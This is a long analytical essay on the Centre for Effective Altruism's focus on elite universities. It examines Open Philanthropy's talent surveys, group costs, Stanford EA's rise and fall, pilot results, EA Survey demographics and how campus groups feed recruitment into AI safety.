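- recruited athletes, who accounted for 24%

None of these things predicted greater success after college, while test scores and academic ratings did. Some EA Forum readers had suggested that colleges might be right to value extracurricular activities as signs of initiative and hard work. The results count against that idea, at least for the outcomes in the study.

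An organiser at Yale looking for future researchers or leaders should therefore pay more attention to students' academic work than to their polish or family connections. Attending an Ivy-Plus college also raised the chance of reaching the top 1% by a similar amount for students from poor, middle-class and rich families. On this evidence, a group that seeks out students from poorer families would have no reason to expect less from them.

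## What groups at elite universities have produced

Many students at elite universities would have impressive careers whether or not they joined an EA group. The most detailed evidence about what the groups added comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. The funder asked people whose careers it expected to be very valuable, from a longtermist perspective, what had helped them most.

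### How the 2020 survey worked

Claire Zabel, the grantmaker whose view of top universities CEA quoted a year later, managed the project and designed the survey with her colleague Eli Rose. They wanted to survey people who worked, or hoped to work, on the problems Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered most important, mainly AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community. They asked well-connected advisers in these fields to recommend people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017.

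The advisers had two guidelines for listing someone. They should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Zabel then adjusted the list. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200. About 90% of them (217) responded, a high rate for a questionnaire that probably took three hours.

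Respondents first answered an open question by listing anything in their lives since their teenage years that had increased their expected impact compared with similar peers, and chose the four most important factors. They did this before seeing a list of 34 influences connected with EA, including 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Peter Singer's writing, and local and student groups. They then rated how much each influence on the list had helped or hindered them.

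Open Philanthropy converted these ratings into "impact points". An influence earned 1 point for each person it had slightly helped, 3 for each person it had helped, and 10 for each person it had helped a lot. It lost points on the same scale for people it had hindered. Respondents could give the top rating to at most three influences. Open Philanthropy expressed each influence's total as a share of all points and published only the top ten results.

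Open Philanthropy also published weighted shares, in which some people's answers counted for more. To set the weights, one adviser read summaries of all 217 respondents' CVs and plans and gave each person a number for the expected altruistic value of their career. Other advisers corrected the numbers they disagreed with, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. For example, suppose one respondent with a weight of 100 says that group A helped a lot, and two respondents, each with a weight of 20, say that group B helped. Without weights, group A gets 10 points and group B gets 6. With weights, group A gets 1,000 and group B gets 120. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so a handful of people could change the weighted results substantially.

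Both steps involve judgement. The data don't show that being helped a lot is worth exactly ten times as much as being slightly helped, and a flatter scale would favour groups with many mildly satisfied members. Rose and Zabel repeatedly said that the weights were guesses. When they reran the analysis without roughly the bottom 30% of respondents, about whom they tended to know least, the main results hardly changed.

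### Where the respondents had studied

Open Philanthropy found that 61% of respondents to its survey had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, as undergraduates or graduate students, and 44% had earned their undergraduate degrees at one. In the 2019 EA Survey, which was much larger and open to anyone in the movement, only about 15% of respondents had a first degree from one of the same 15. Open Philanthropy made its list by averaging two international rankings, which don't cover liberal arts colleges. Adding Berkeley to the list would have raised the 61% to 66%.

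The undergraduate figures are the better comparison, partly because Oxford housed two research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, which probably attracted graduate students who were already interested in longtermism. If the 2019 survey gives a fair picture of the movement, a member with a first degree from a top-15 university was about four and a half times as likely as any other member to be in the 2020 sample:

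(44 ÷ 15) ÷ (56 ÷ 85) ≈ 4.5

This big difference fits the belief that elite universities produce an unusually large share of the people longtermist funders want, but it would also appear if the advisers mostly knew people from those universities. Rose and Zabel expected to have missed many promising people because neither they nor their advisers had met them. Even in a sample chosen this way, more than half of the respondents had done their first degree elsewhere.

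The share of people with a first degree from a top-15 university was 44% whether the funder counted everyone equally or weighted them by how much its advisers expected of them. So within the sample, advisers did not on average expect more of graduates of universities such as Oxford or Stanford than of other people. One possible explanation is that students from less famous universities had to be exceptional before an adviser heard of them. Another is that a funder learns little from a person's university once it can see their work.

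Student numbers also change the picture. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, and about 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge. That is roughly 15 people from MIT and 17 from Oxford. But MIT had only about 4,500 undergraduates in 2019, while Oxford had about 12,000:

- MIT: 15 ÷ 4,500 = 3.3 respondents per 1,000 undergraduates
- Oxford: 17 ÷ 12,000 = 1.4 respondents per 1,000 undergraduates

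An MIT student was therefore more than twice as likely as an Oxford student to end up in the sample. The true gap may be closer to three times, because many English degrees take three years and American ones four, so Oxford's 12,000 places produce more graduates a year than the same number would at an American university. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, and Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to Oxford's.

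The groups at MIT and Yale were not among those that got most of the credit. MIT produced respondents at a higher rate than Oxford without a group of the same standing, which suggests that the kind of student a university admits can matter more than its group. Some MIT students may have gone to groups at Harvard, which is in the same city. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose concluded more hopefully that there might be room for much more impact at places such as MIT and Princeton.

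### How much credit the groups received

Of the 217 respondents, 155 had had some contact with a local group, and between them they mentioned 66 groups. Open Philanthropy divided the points that groups received as follows:

| | Share of points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
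| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The groups at four universities got about half of the credit. Those at the other eleven top universities together got 12% of the points, or 8% by weight. That is about 1% per university, compared with 11% for each of the leading four. A university's high ranking was therefore not enough to make its group successful.

Groups at universities outside the top 15 also earned a larger share of the weighted points (15%) than of the unweighted ones (8%), so the advisers considered the people these groups had helped more promising than average. Berkeley accounts for about 4 of those 15 percentage points. Weighting lowered the share of city and other non-university groups from 36% to 24%. Each figure is based on so few people that one or two respondents with very large weights could explain much of these differences.

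Groups at top-15 universities got 56% of the points, and 61% of respondents had studied at one of those universities. If every respondent had belonged to one group at their university and found it equally helpful, the top-15 groups would have got about 61% of the points. However, city groups got a large share of the points. Of the points that went to university groups, 88% went to those at top-15 universities, well above their share of respondents. Students elsewhere seem to have got less from a university group, perhaps because many of their universities didn't have one.

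Groups mattered a good deal to these people, but their ranking depended on how the question was asked. On the open questions, local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, by weight. When respondents were given a list of 34 influences, groups came fourth or seventh. Rose thought the answers to the list deserved more suspicion by default, because people asked whether an organisation helped them may instead say whether they like it. The results for individual universities come mostly from the list, because there was too little data to break down the open answers by university.

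No single influence received more than 10% of all impact points. If groups received at most 10%, and half of that went to groups at the four leading universities, then those universities' groups accounted for at most about 5% of the help that respondents reported getting from things connected with EA.

### Why the leading groups may have scored so well

The four leading groups had a head start over some groups at other top universities, which began only in 2016 or later. The survey was also poor at picking up recent work. Open Philanthropy found that the median respondent first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015, at age 20, and came to an adviser's attention two to four years later. Rose thought most of the reported help happened between 2015 and 2018. An excellent group founded in 2017 could therefore be almost absent from the results.

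A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited. Someone able to start a good group at Harvard was probably promising already, so part of the group's score reflects the founder's ability rather than the group's effect. Their answers are still some evidence of the group's value, because some explained that being responsible for a group had made them more involved in EA. This benefit is real but reaches only a few organisers on each campus.

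The groups also had unequal resources. In 2019 a CEA grant paid Stanford's organiser for most of a working week, while the organiser at the University of Mississippi worked five to ten unpaid hours. Students in Oxford could meet researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and staff at CEA's office. If these advantages explain the results, similar help might have produced similar results elsewhere. Open Philanthropy did not adjust its scores for the size or cost of any influence.

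The sample also consists almost entirely of success stories. A group could have put off fifty good students for every one it helped without this appearing in the data, because people who were put off completely never became respondents. Rose acknowledged this limit. It applies to groups everywhere, but it would make large, intense groups look better than gentler ones if intensity inspires some people and repels others.

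The survey is good evidence that a few groups at elite universities helped a meaningful number of the people longtermist funders wanted. But it is weak evidence that the same money and effort would have achieved less at other universities, because hardly any other university had received them.

CEA was still using this kind of evidence in 2024, when it advertised the job of leading its pilot. It cited an Open Philanthropy survey in which people named the four things that had mattered most to them and mentioned university groups more often than any other community-building effort. CEA called the survey "recent" but did not name or date it. The question closely resembles the open question from 2020, and no later survey with results for individual universities appears to be public. A result for university groups in general supports having such groups but does not show which universities should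 have them.

### Cost per highly engaged person

The best guide to what CEA was willing to spend is a reply to critics from a member of its Campus Specialist team in early 2022. CEA then expected each specialist to help at least eight people a year become highly engaged, and one campus group was already looking to spend about $1 million a year. The staff member was fairly confident that CEA would give a specialist $3 million a year by 2025 if the specialist had a good use for it, and thought specialists probably would have one.

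The cost per highly engaged person depends on whether the target of eight people a year applies to each specialist or to the whole campus team. The list of what a multi-million-dollar budget might buy included salaries for a team of ten. If each of the ten met the target, the campus would produce 80 highly engaged people a year.

| Annual spending | Cost per person, if 8 a year | Cost per person, if 80 a year |
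|---|---|---|
| One specialist's starting salary in the US | $8,400–$10,000 | – |
| $1 million | $125,000 | $12,500 |
| $3 million | $375,000 | $37,500 |

Eighty a year is very optimistic. It is about 7% of an MIT graduating class, and CEA believed that the best campuses were then producing eight to ten. None of these figures allows for people who would have become highly engaged anyway. If only one in five became highly engaged because of the campus work, each cost per person is five times higher. A campus that spent $1 million a year and produced eight highly engaged people would then have spent $625,000 for each person it influenced.

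CEA's estimate of a graduate's value was high enough to justify even this cost. At $8 million each, before adjusting for what would have happened anyway, eight graduates would be worth $64 million. With both of the earlier pessimistic changes to that estimate, each graduate is worth $160,000, and eight are worth $1.28 million. A campus costing $1 million would then just about pay for itself, but one costing $3 million would not.

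It would be unfair to charge the whole budget to eight students, though. The other possible uses included:

- prestigious scholarships and summer research fellowships
- retreats organised by an outside events company
- a place for students to work together, and seed money for their projects
- a weekly mini-conference, which one group was already running for around 70 people
- a full EA conference at the university

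Many of these would help people who did not study there. The group that wanted $1 million ran online programmes for participants around the world. A fair calculation would divide the budget between people on campus and everyone else, but CEA did not publish such a breakdown.

The critic had asked how CEA could be confident that spending millions on one campus was better than building communities in ten countries. The staff member thought this was the wrong comparison because CEA was doing both, and proposed comparing the campus with the least valuable thing the movement was funding. This standard was easier to meet in early 2022, when FTX's founder was giving large sums and the movement had more money than good ways to spend it. After FTX collapsed that November, a campus would have had to compete with much better uses of the money.

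CEA also had a more useful measure, the number of highly engaged people created per full-time member of staff. The staff member described finding out how to maximise this as CEA's "guiding star". Comparing focus universities with all the others on this measure would have helped considerably to settle the question. CEA doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, either before it closed the programme a few months later or since.

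### The rise and fall of Stanford's group

Stanford's group, one of the four that did so well in the survey, shows how much a group's results can change at the same university. In its first year, it met irregularly, with at most four people. According to Richard, in *Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned*, it later met twice a week with 20 to 25 people. He thought a group was likely to survive for a few years once it had some committed members besides its founder, but warned that the next difficulty would probably come when the original members left.

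Stanford's effective altruism group became inactive in 2016, after the strong membership of 2015 had left. For the next few years it had effectively one organiser, Jake McKinnon, who ran a poorly attended weekly discussion and an occasional talk. Throughout this time Stanford was admitting the same kind of students as before, and it is in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of the movement's main centres.

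The recovery owed a lot to chance. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a student at Stanford, told 80,000 Hours that he had found the group's meetings intimidating and often used his homework as an excuse to stay away. In 2019 he took the place of another member who could not attend a CEA retreat for organisers. There he learned about CEA's grants for community builders and decided organising would be a better use of his time than the teaching work he had been considering. McKinnon had also begun to look seriously for successors, and spent many hours talking to a few interested newcomers.

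Within a year, Stanford EA was one of the largest groups in EA. *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021) reports that its organiser worked about 40 hours a week on a CEA grant, alongside a master's degree, although a good introductory course and personal conversations alone would have taken 10 to 20 hours a week. It also reports that by August 2021, about ten students who had known little about EA had become very committed to EA careers, and five or more who were already committed had received useful help. It is unclear whether this took one year or two, so the group produced between five and ten newly committed students a year. CEA's target of eight was therefore about what one of the best groups in the world had achieved with a nearly full-time organiser.

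Much of the Stanford group's work reached people outside the university. Its members ran the first worldwide editions of CEA's online introductory courses, for more than 500 people, and an online conference on existential risks with over 1,000 attendees. They also helped set up the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a research and teaching programme that took about 70 summer interns and depended on two Stanford faculty directors and money from Open Philanthropy. These projects are the best argument that an elite campus offers something extra, since professors and funders may be more willing to back students there. But a capable team at Purdue could have run the online courses just as well.

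Stanford EA's success did not last, and by 2025 it was among the groups that CEA had to revive. An undated page on its website, *Meet the Team*, said the group was recruiting board members because previous leaders were leaving for "career opportunities". A group that is better at launching people's careers loses its leaders faster.

Stanford was one of the four universities that together earned about half of the credit in the 2020 survey, even though its group was barely active for much of the period in which most of the reported help took place. Its points may have come largely from the group's 2015 members and from the revival that began in 2019. If so, Stanford's score reflected two talented sets of organisers more than a lasting advantage of the university.

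### Results of the pilot

The ten pilot universities are the closest thing to a test of whether CEA can produce such results deliberately. In autumn 2024 CEA reported early feedback from the organisers, who rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.6 out of 10, compared with 9.1 for its ordinary mentoring. Their motivation rose from 7.2 to 8.4 during the August retreat. Nearly all the groups had at least 20 applicants for their introductory courses. But the earlier programmes ended even though their organisers were satisfied, and students apply for these courses well before any change in their careers.

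In 2025, the pilot groups slightly more than doubled their numbers of highly engaged members and graduates of their introductory programs. Li and colleagues list the growth as 233% and 209%, but those percentages are the new totals divided by the old ones. The actual increases were 133% and 108%. Attendance at introductory events more than tripled, from 205 to 638.

If there were still ten groups in 2025, their 84 highly engaged members averaged 8.4 per group, up from 3.6. That is above CEA's 2027 target of eight, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The target is for eight new people a year who take significant action, while the published figure counts all highly engaged members during the year, some of whom may also have been counted in 2024. The average could also reflect one or two strong groups and several weak ones. The target for introductory courses is easier to check,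 and the groups were less than halfway there, with an average of about 24 graduates against a goal of 50.

These results can also test whether students at elite universities are more likely to become committed once a group has reached them:

| Highly engaged members per 100 introductory graduates | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot groups | 32 | 36 |
| Groups with broad support | 31 | 39 |

There is almost no difference. The ratio is rough, because many highly engaged members will have taken the course in an earlier year and the figures for the broadly supported groups are rounded estimates. Still, the pilot's members do not seem to become committed more easily than students elsewhere, which suggests that the case for the pilot has to rest on what they later achieve.

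Pijpers estimated that staff spent about 20% of their time on the pilot and at least 30% on broad support, which allows a rough version of the comparison CEA had in mind in 2022. In 2024 the pilot groups had 1.8 highly engaged members for each percentage point of staff time, and the other groups had up to 6.7, more than three times as many. But many of the other groups would have existed without CEA's help, and the pilot had only just begun. Later gains were split between the two sets of groups much more nearly in proportion to staff time. Someone who thinks a highly engaged student at Harvard will achieve four times as much as one at Georgia Tech could accept these figures and still prefer the pilot.

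The pilot is far cheaper than the campuses CEA imagined in 2022. CEA offered the pilot's leader a US salary of between $106,667 and $152,849 a year. Three such salaries would come to about $3,800 to $5,500 for each of the 84 highly engaged members. Grants, retreats and other staff would add to that, but the total is unlikely to come near $125,000 a person.

CEA has started to collect data that could show what these students go on to do. It uses public LinkedIn profiles to count people who took part in its programmes within the previous three years and now hold a high-impact job. Li and colleagues estimate that this number grew from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, though they had to extrapolate the last part of the year because of a problem with the data supplier. They do not claim that CEA caused all of these careers, and they give no separate figure for people from the pilot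 universities. Rory Fenton, who joined CEA in January 2026 to build up its evaluation work, told a reader that measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations was a top priority, but that he was still learning about the organisation.

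## Whether the strategy made effective altruism socially narrower

Critics of the strategy feared that recruiting at places like Harvard and Oxford would make the movement more privileged and more uniform. CEA's counts of members and careers do not cover people's backgrounds, so the main evidence is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire for people who consider themselves effective altruists, which Rethink Priorities now runs. The survey took place in 2019 and 2020, before the Campus Specialist programme; in 2022, the year the programme ended; and around December 2024, five months after the pilot began. The 2024 survey appears to be the latest with published results on members' backgrounds, and Rethink Priorities planned the next full one for 2026.

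### Who answers the survey

Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so Rethink Priorities cannot draw a random sample or check its results against the true membership. Its survey relies on people who follow a link. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, a technical supplement to the 2020 survey, shows that 23% of that year's respondents found the survey through 80,000 Hours, 20% through the EA Forum and 15% through local groups. Most of the others came through newsletters, emails to earlier respondents and shared links.

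Each source of respondents reaches different people. Of those who came from local groups, 63% were men, 76% were White and 22% lived in the US. Of those who came from LessWrong, a forum about rationality, or from Reddit pages about the blog Slate Star Codex, 84% were men, 85% were White and 65% lived in the US. The movement can therefore seem to change just because the organisers advertised the survey in different places.

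People who are loosely involved are probably less likely to answer the survey. In 2020, 60% of the respondents who didn't want to hear about the next survey were men, compared with about 74% of the others. If these respondents resemble the people who never answer, the survey overstates the share of men. The number of respondents fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024, so a group's share could rise even if fewer of its members answered.

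### University background

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports where people took their first degrees. Of the 2,513 respondents, 1,556 gave a valid answer, of whom 7.7% had attended Oxford or Cambridge and 6.8% an Ivy League university. One of the world's top 20 universities had been attended by 20% (310 people). Even if no one else in the survey had attended a top-20 university, the share would still be 12% of all respondents. The movement already drew heavily on elite universities before the Campus Specialist programme, although most members had studied elsewhere.

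Later surveys asked about universities differently or reported the answers in different ways:

| Survey | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | University of first degree | 7.7% Oxford or Cambridge, 20% top 20 |
| 2020 | Any university attended | 8.7% Oxford or Cambridge |
| 2022 | Universities attended | 11.8% top 10, 18.4% top 25, 38% top 100 |
| 2024 | Any university attended, up to five | about 30% top 25, almost 80% top 200 |

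The apparent rise in the share of respondents from top 25 universities, from 18% in 2022 to 30% in 2024, is hard to believe. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss put 61.3% of respondents outside the top 250, while in 2024 only about 20% were outside the top 200. That is an implausibly large change for two years. The 2022 figures also leave almost nobody at universities ranked between 101 and 250. Perhaps the 2022 analysis counted people who named no university as outside the rankings.

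The rise from 20% in 2019 to 30% in 2024 is not good evidence of change either, because the later question included graduate degrees. When the EA Survey changed its question in 2020, the share from Oxford and Cambridge rose from 7.7% to 8.7%. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the share from top-15 universities was about 1.4 times as high when graduate degrees were included. The same proportional increases would raise 20% to 23% or 28%, and counting 25 universities instead of 20 would add a little more. The new question could explain most of the rise.

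The 2020 and 2024 surveys are the most comparable because both asked about any university. In 2024, Oxford had 4.7% and Cambridge 3.5%, a total of about 8%, slightly below the 2020 figure. But it is unclear whether these are percentages of respondents or of all the universities they named. Respondents named 1.57 universities each on average, so if the percentages are of universities named, nearly 13% of respondents would have attended one of the two. The published results therefore can't show whether the share from elite universities rose, fell or stayed the same.

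### Class

Almost all the information on class comes from one year. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports that 17.2% of respondents were in the first generation of their family to attend university. The figure was 11.5% for people living in the US and 20.5% for those in the UK.

For an American comparison, 33% of US students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college. That proportion had been falling, so the gap in 2020 was probably smaller than this suggests. The 33% figure also covers all postsecondary students, while the EA respondents had studied at many different times, some of them abroad. Rethink Priorities gave no equivalent for Britain, so it is hard to tell whether 20.5% is low.

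Rethink Priorities also mentioned that about 15% of Harvard's students were first-generation. If the definitions match, American effective altruists were slightly less likely than Harvard undergraduates to be first-generation students. Recruiting at elite universities cannot fully explain this, since most members had not attended one. People whose parents had no university education must also have been less likely to join for other reasons, such as where they heard about EA, how much its ideas appealed to them or whether they felt welcome.

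The 2020 survey also asked whether money or unstable employment had been a major worry in childhood. A small minority said it often or always had been, but other surveys don't use this question, so the result can't be compared with the general public. Current income is a poor substitute for class background, because over a third of respondents were students.

Neither question appears in the published results for 2022 or 2024. This is a serious gap because elite American colleges favour applicants from rich families, so class is where a focus on these colleges seems most likely to have had an effect.

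### Gender, ethnicity and country

Gender and ethnicity are easier to compare across years, because the 2024 results include earlier figures for both on the same basis. The questions on country are all about where people live now.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70.2% | 70.5% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Women | 27.5% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| White | 80.5% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
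| Living in the US | 39% | 39% | – | 34% |
| Living in the UK | 16% | – | – | 13.5% |

On the common basis, the share of White respondents fell by 6.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2024, more than chance in sampling would easily explain. Rethink Priorities originally reported that 83% of respondents in 2020 chose "White" and that 76% chose only that. Comparing the 76% with the 75% for 2024 would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed. The survey's ethnic categories come from the American and British censuses, though, and may not suit people elsewhere.

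The gender balance has hardly changed since 2018. Women's share rose in 2022 and fell again in 2024, but the fall may partly reflect who heard about the survey. In 2024, 14.6% of respondents found the survey through the blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. If 84% of them were men, as among those who came from similar sites in 2020, then 66.2% of the other respondents were men, the same as in 2022. This estimate is rough because some of the blog's readers probably answered in 2022 too.

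In both the 2022 and 2024 surveys, people who had joined recently were more likely to be women than people who had joined earlier. This could mean that EA was recruiting more women or that women were leaving sooner than men. Sleegers and Moss tested the second explanation by checking whether the share of men among people who joined in the same year rose from one survey to the next, as it would if women left sooner. They found no consistent sign of this.

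The US and the UK together accounted for about 55% of respondents in 2019 and 48% in 2024. Most of the rest lived in other rich countries. About 7% of respondents in 2024 lived in low- and middle-income countries, half of them in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

### How newcomers find effective altruism

If university groups were making the movement narrower, people who came through them should be less diverse than people who came by other routes. The 2024 results give the percentage of men, women, White and non-White respondents who named each route. Combining these percentages with the number of people in each category gives a rough picture of who came by each one:

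| Route | Women, as a share of men and women | Non-White |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA from a local or university group | 38% | 34% |
| First heard of EA from 80,000 Hours | 34% | 36% |
| First heard of EA from a podcast | 17% | 10% |
| Online courses helped them get involved | 39% | 41% |
| A book helped them get involved | no clear difference | 18% |
| All respondents | 28% | 25% |

Groups brought in a larger share of women and non-White people than the movement had as a whole, and a much larger share than podcasts did, even though anyone can listen to a podcast for free. In 2022, the writer Sam Harris's show accounted for 63% of the podcasts that respondents named. Replying to a reader of *EA Survey 2022*, its analysts reported that 87% of the people who had first heard of EA from Harris were men and 86% were White.

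The online courses did at least as well as groups on both measures, and they are open to students anywhere. Someone who wants a more varied movement could therefore reasonably prefer online courses to extra organisers at Yale. But some people join a course after hearing about it from a group, so the two routes overlap.

The comparison is limited because the survey combines city groups with university groups and does not separate Harvard's group from Georgia Tech's. People who come through groups also tend to be young and recent members, who are more diverse however they joined. In 2019, 26% of respondents from top-20 universities were women, almost the same as in the whole sample. The survey's published results do not break down class background by how people joined. A group at Yale could have equal numbers of men and women and students of many ethnicities, and still consist mostly of people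 from rich families.

### Other causes

The movement was socially narrow long before it had focus universities. In its surveys, 76% of respondents were men in 2014, and 88.5% of respondents were White in 2017. It began in Oxford and at first spread through friends, philosophy books and websites such as LessWrong, where 39% of the 2014 respondents first heard of it.

Jobs also draw members to a few places. Almost 20% of respondents in 2024 lived in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington or New York. About a third of those living in the UK came from another country, so a Brazilian who moves to London for an EA job adds to the British total. Most respondents live outside the main centres, but those in London, Washington and especially Oxford are unusually likely to describe themselves as highly engaged.

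In 2022 and 2024, highly ranked universities in countries where English isn't the main language had fewer EA members than their rankings would predict. This could be because most EA writing is in English or because the movement did less outreach there. The 2024 survey report suggested that outreach and language both helped to explain the large numbers from Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard.

EA's ideas may also appeal mainly to graduates. In Rethink Priorities' survey of the American public, *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, 9.2% of college graduates had heard of EA by a generous definition, compared with 3.7% of high school graduates. If the two groups were the same size, college graduates would make up 71% of those who had heard of it. But 94% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey had a degree or were studying for one. Graduates therefore seem more likely both to hear of EA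 and to join once they have.

Outreach at elite universities had a smaller effect on awareness of EA than one might expect. About 7.9% of students at top-50 universities had heard of EA, compared with 7% of all students. On a stricter definition, the figures were 4.1% and 2.8%. *Pulse 2024*, a later survey of American adults, found that awareness was higher among men and people with higher incomes, and lower among Black respondents. Most respondents were no longer students, so campus groups are unlikely to explain much of this pattern.

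A movement can also stay socially narrow after the original reasons for it have gone. One reader of the 2022 results pointed out that many people prefer a community with a fair number of people like them. A student whose parents never went to university may visit a group, meet nobody with a similar background and not return. Changing this would take deliberate effort.

### Created, preserved or neither

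The surveys give little evidence that the strategy made EA socially narrow. After the focus-university years, the movement was less White, less concentrated in the US and the UK, and about as male as before. The baseline for these comparisons is imperfect, because CEA was already paying organisers at places such as Stanford in 2019.

The surveys could easily have missed an effect, though. Only about 8% of respondents in 2024 had first heard of EA through a local or university group. If the strategy had made this 8% ten percentage points more male, the share of men in the whole movement would have risen by less than one point, which is within the survey's margin of error of about two points. Groups have more influence on the movement's core. Among highly engaged respondents, 40.5% said a group had helped them get involved, compared with 19% of the others. A narrowing among the people who get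 EA jobs and grants could therefore be much larger than the overall results suggest.

The strategy more plausibly preserved the existing narrowness in university background and class. CEA gave extra help to groups at universities that were already well represented and admit relatively few first-generation students. The same effort in Manila or at Purdue would probably have brought in a wider range of people. But this is an inference from where CEA spent its effort. The survey results are equally consistent with the strategy having made no difference to the movement's make-up. CEA could easily test the inference by asking members of its pilot groups and other groups whether their parents went to university.

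## How the strategy affects who enters AI safety

AI safety is a small field, so a few hundred recruits can change who works in it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. If many of the newcomers came through groups at the same few universities, those groups could have a much larger effect on AI safety than on EA as a whole.

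One common route into the field starts with an introductory EA course. The student then joins an AI safety reading group on the same campus, wins a place on a selective research or policy programme, and finds a job. CEA's choice of universities directly affects only the introductory course. Other organisations pay for the AI safety groups, run the programmes and do the hiring.

The best evidence that campus groups matter comes from a survey Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 as a successor to its 2020 one. It asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published some of the answers:

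| Influence named without prompting | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS, a research programme | 6 | 2% |
| Online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

This is probably the unnamed survey that CEA cited when it advertised for someone to lead its pilot. Asya makes grants at Coefficient Giving, which chose the respondents and had funded many of the programmes they named, so the survey was likely to reach people Coefficient Giving's grants had helped. The published results are a good argument for having campus groups, but they combine all universities, so they don't show that a group at Harvard does more than one in Queensland.

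### The Boston case for Harvard and MIT

Gil (2022), an organiser in Boston, wrote *The Impact of EA Community Building in Cambridge MA* to attract full-time staff to work with students at Harvard and MIT. Gil claimed that no other two-by-two-mile area was more important for recruiting young people to work on the world's most pressing problems.

Much of the evidence was a list of alumni. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and Nate Thomas, the founder of Redwood Research, had gone to MIT. Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, had gone to Harvard. Gil added that about 8% of the world's billionaires had attended one of the two universities. Gil also found that four of ten randomly chosen gold medallists from the 2018 International Mathematical Olympiad had gone to MIT.

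The list names successes without counting how many AI safety researchers studied elsewhere. The olympiad sample is more useful because Gil chose it at random, but it includes only ten people, so the true share at MIT could be from about 12% to 74%. Gil also wrote that Harvard and MIT did not yet have the organising staff and facilities that Oxford had. The alumni are therefore evidence that the two universities attract suitable people, but not that paid organisers there would produce more of them.

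Gil had heard other effective altruists say that another Paul Christiano would be worth dozens of average AI safety researchers. How far this favours MIT depends on the chances of finding such a researcher there and elsewhere, which Gil did not estimate. If a top researcher is worth 24 average ones, and 2% of recruits at MIT reach that level compared with 1% elsewhere, the expected value of a recruit is 1.46 average researchers at MIT and 1.23 elsewhere, a difference of about a fifth. If the chances are 10% and 1%, a recruit from MIT is worth 2.7 times as much.

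Gil estimated the value of an organiser by considering what would happen if a good candidate turned down a job in Boston. Finding someone comparable would take another 6 to 12 months, and Gil's "very rough guess" was that the movement would have 2 to 8 fewer highly engaged EAs because of the delay. That is close to CEA's target of eight a year for each Campus Specialist, but more ambitious, because Gil counted only students who would not otherwise have become highly engaged.

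### What a well-funded group offers

In late 2022, four organisers announced a new organisation in *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. One of them was Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had helped to revive Stanford's EA group. The initiative supports the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, and Open Philanthropy later gave it $1.17 million for the groups' operating costs. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists three other grants, worth about $1 million in total, for outreach, teaching and a workshop for organisers.

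Some of this support lets students meet people who could later hire them. Teal's job advertisement *Workshops and Events Lead* describes Harvard–MIT workshops held outside the city five times a year, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests. The new employee would invite guests from leading AI safety organisations and help increase the number of workshops to eight a year. A student at most other universities would have to travel to a conference to meet so many researchers. Students elsewhere in Boston can also benefit, since MAIA, the MIT group, has several hundred members and describes itself as a hub for people from across the city.

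Asya collected eight career stories that show how such meetings can affect people's careers. One student joined the Harvard group's reading group and met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat. He then applied to MATS, spent the programme at Redwood and stayed on to work there. Another Harvard student interned at Redwood, became director of the Harvard group and later joined OpenAI. A member of Oxford's EA group heard about a summer research programme from another member, went on to a fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and then applied to Open Philanthropy.

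Three of the eight people came through groups at Harvard or Oxford. Asya chose people whose work she thought valuable, so their stories illustrate how the route can work but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Based on such examples, she suspects that people who had engaged with the ideas in a detached way online start to take a career change seriously when they meet others at a similar stage.

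### The Washington Post investigation

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku reported in the *Washington Post* that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the US and Europe within a year and a half (reprinted in the *Anchorage Daily News* as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, 2023). Students paid by Open Philanthropy led many of them. An undergraduate leader could receive up to $80,000 a year and $14,500 for health insurance, with up to $100,000 more for the group's expenses.

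Her main example was Gabriel Mukobi, who joined Stanford's EA group when his main concern was animal welfare. He initially doubted that AI could wipe out humanity, but by 2022 rapid progress in the field had made the warnings seem more credible to him, and he helped found Stanford AI Alignment. About 100 students had completed its courses by the time of the article. Mukobi came to AI safety through EA, but his email advertising the group's seminar did not mention EA or longtermism, so new members could join without first being involved in EA.

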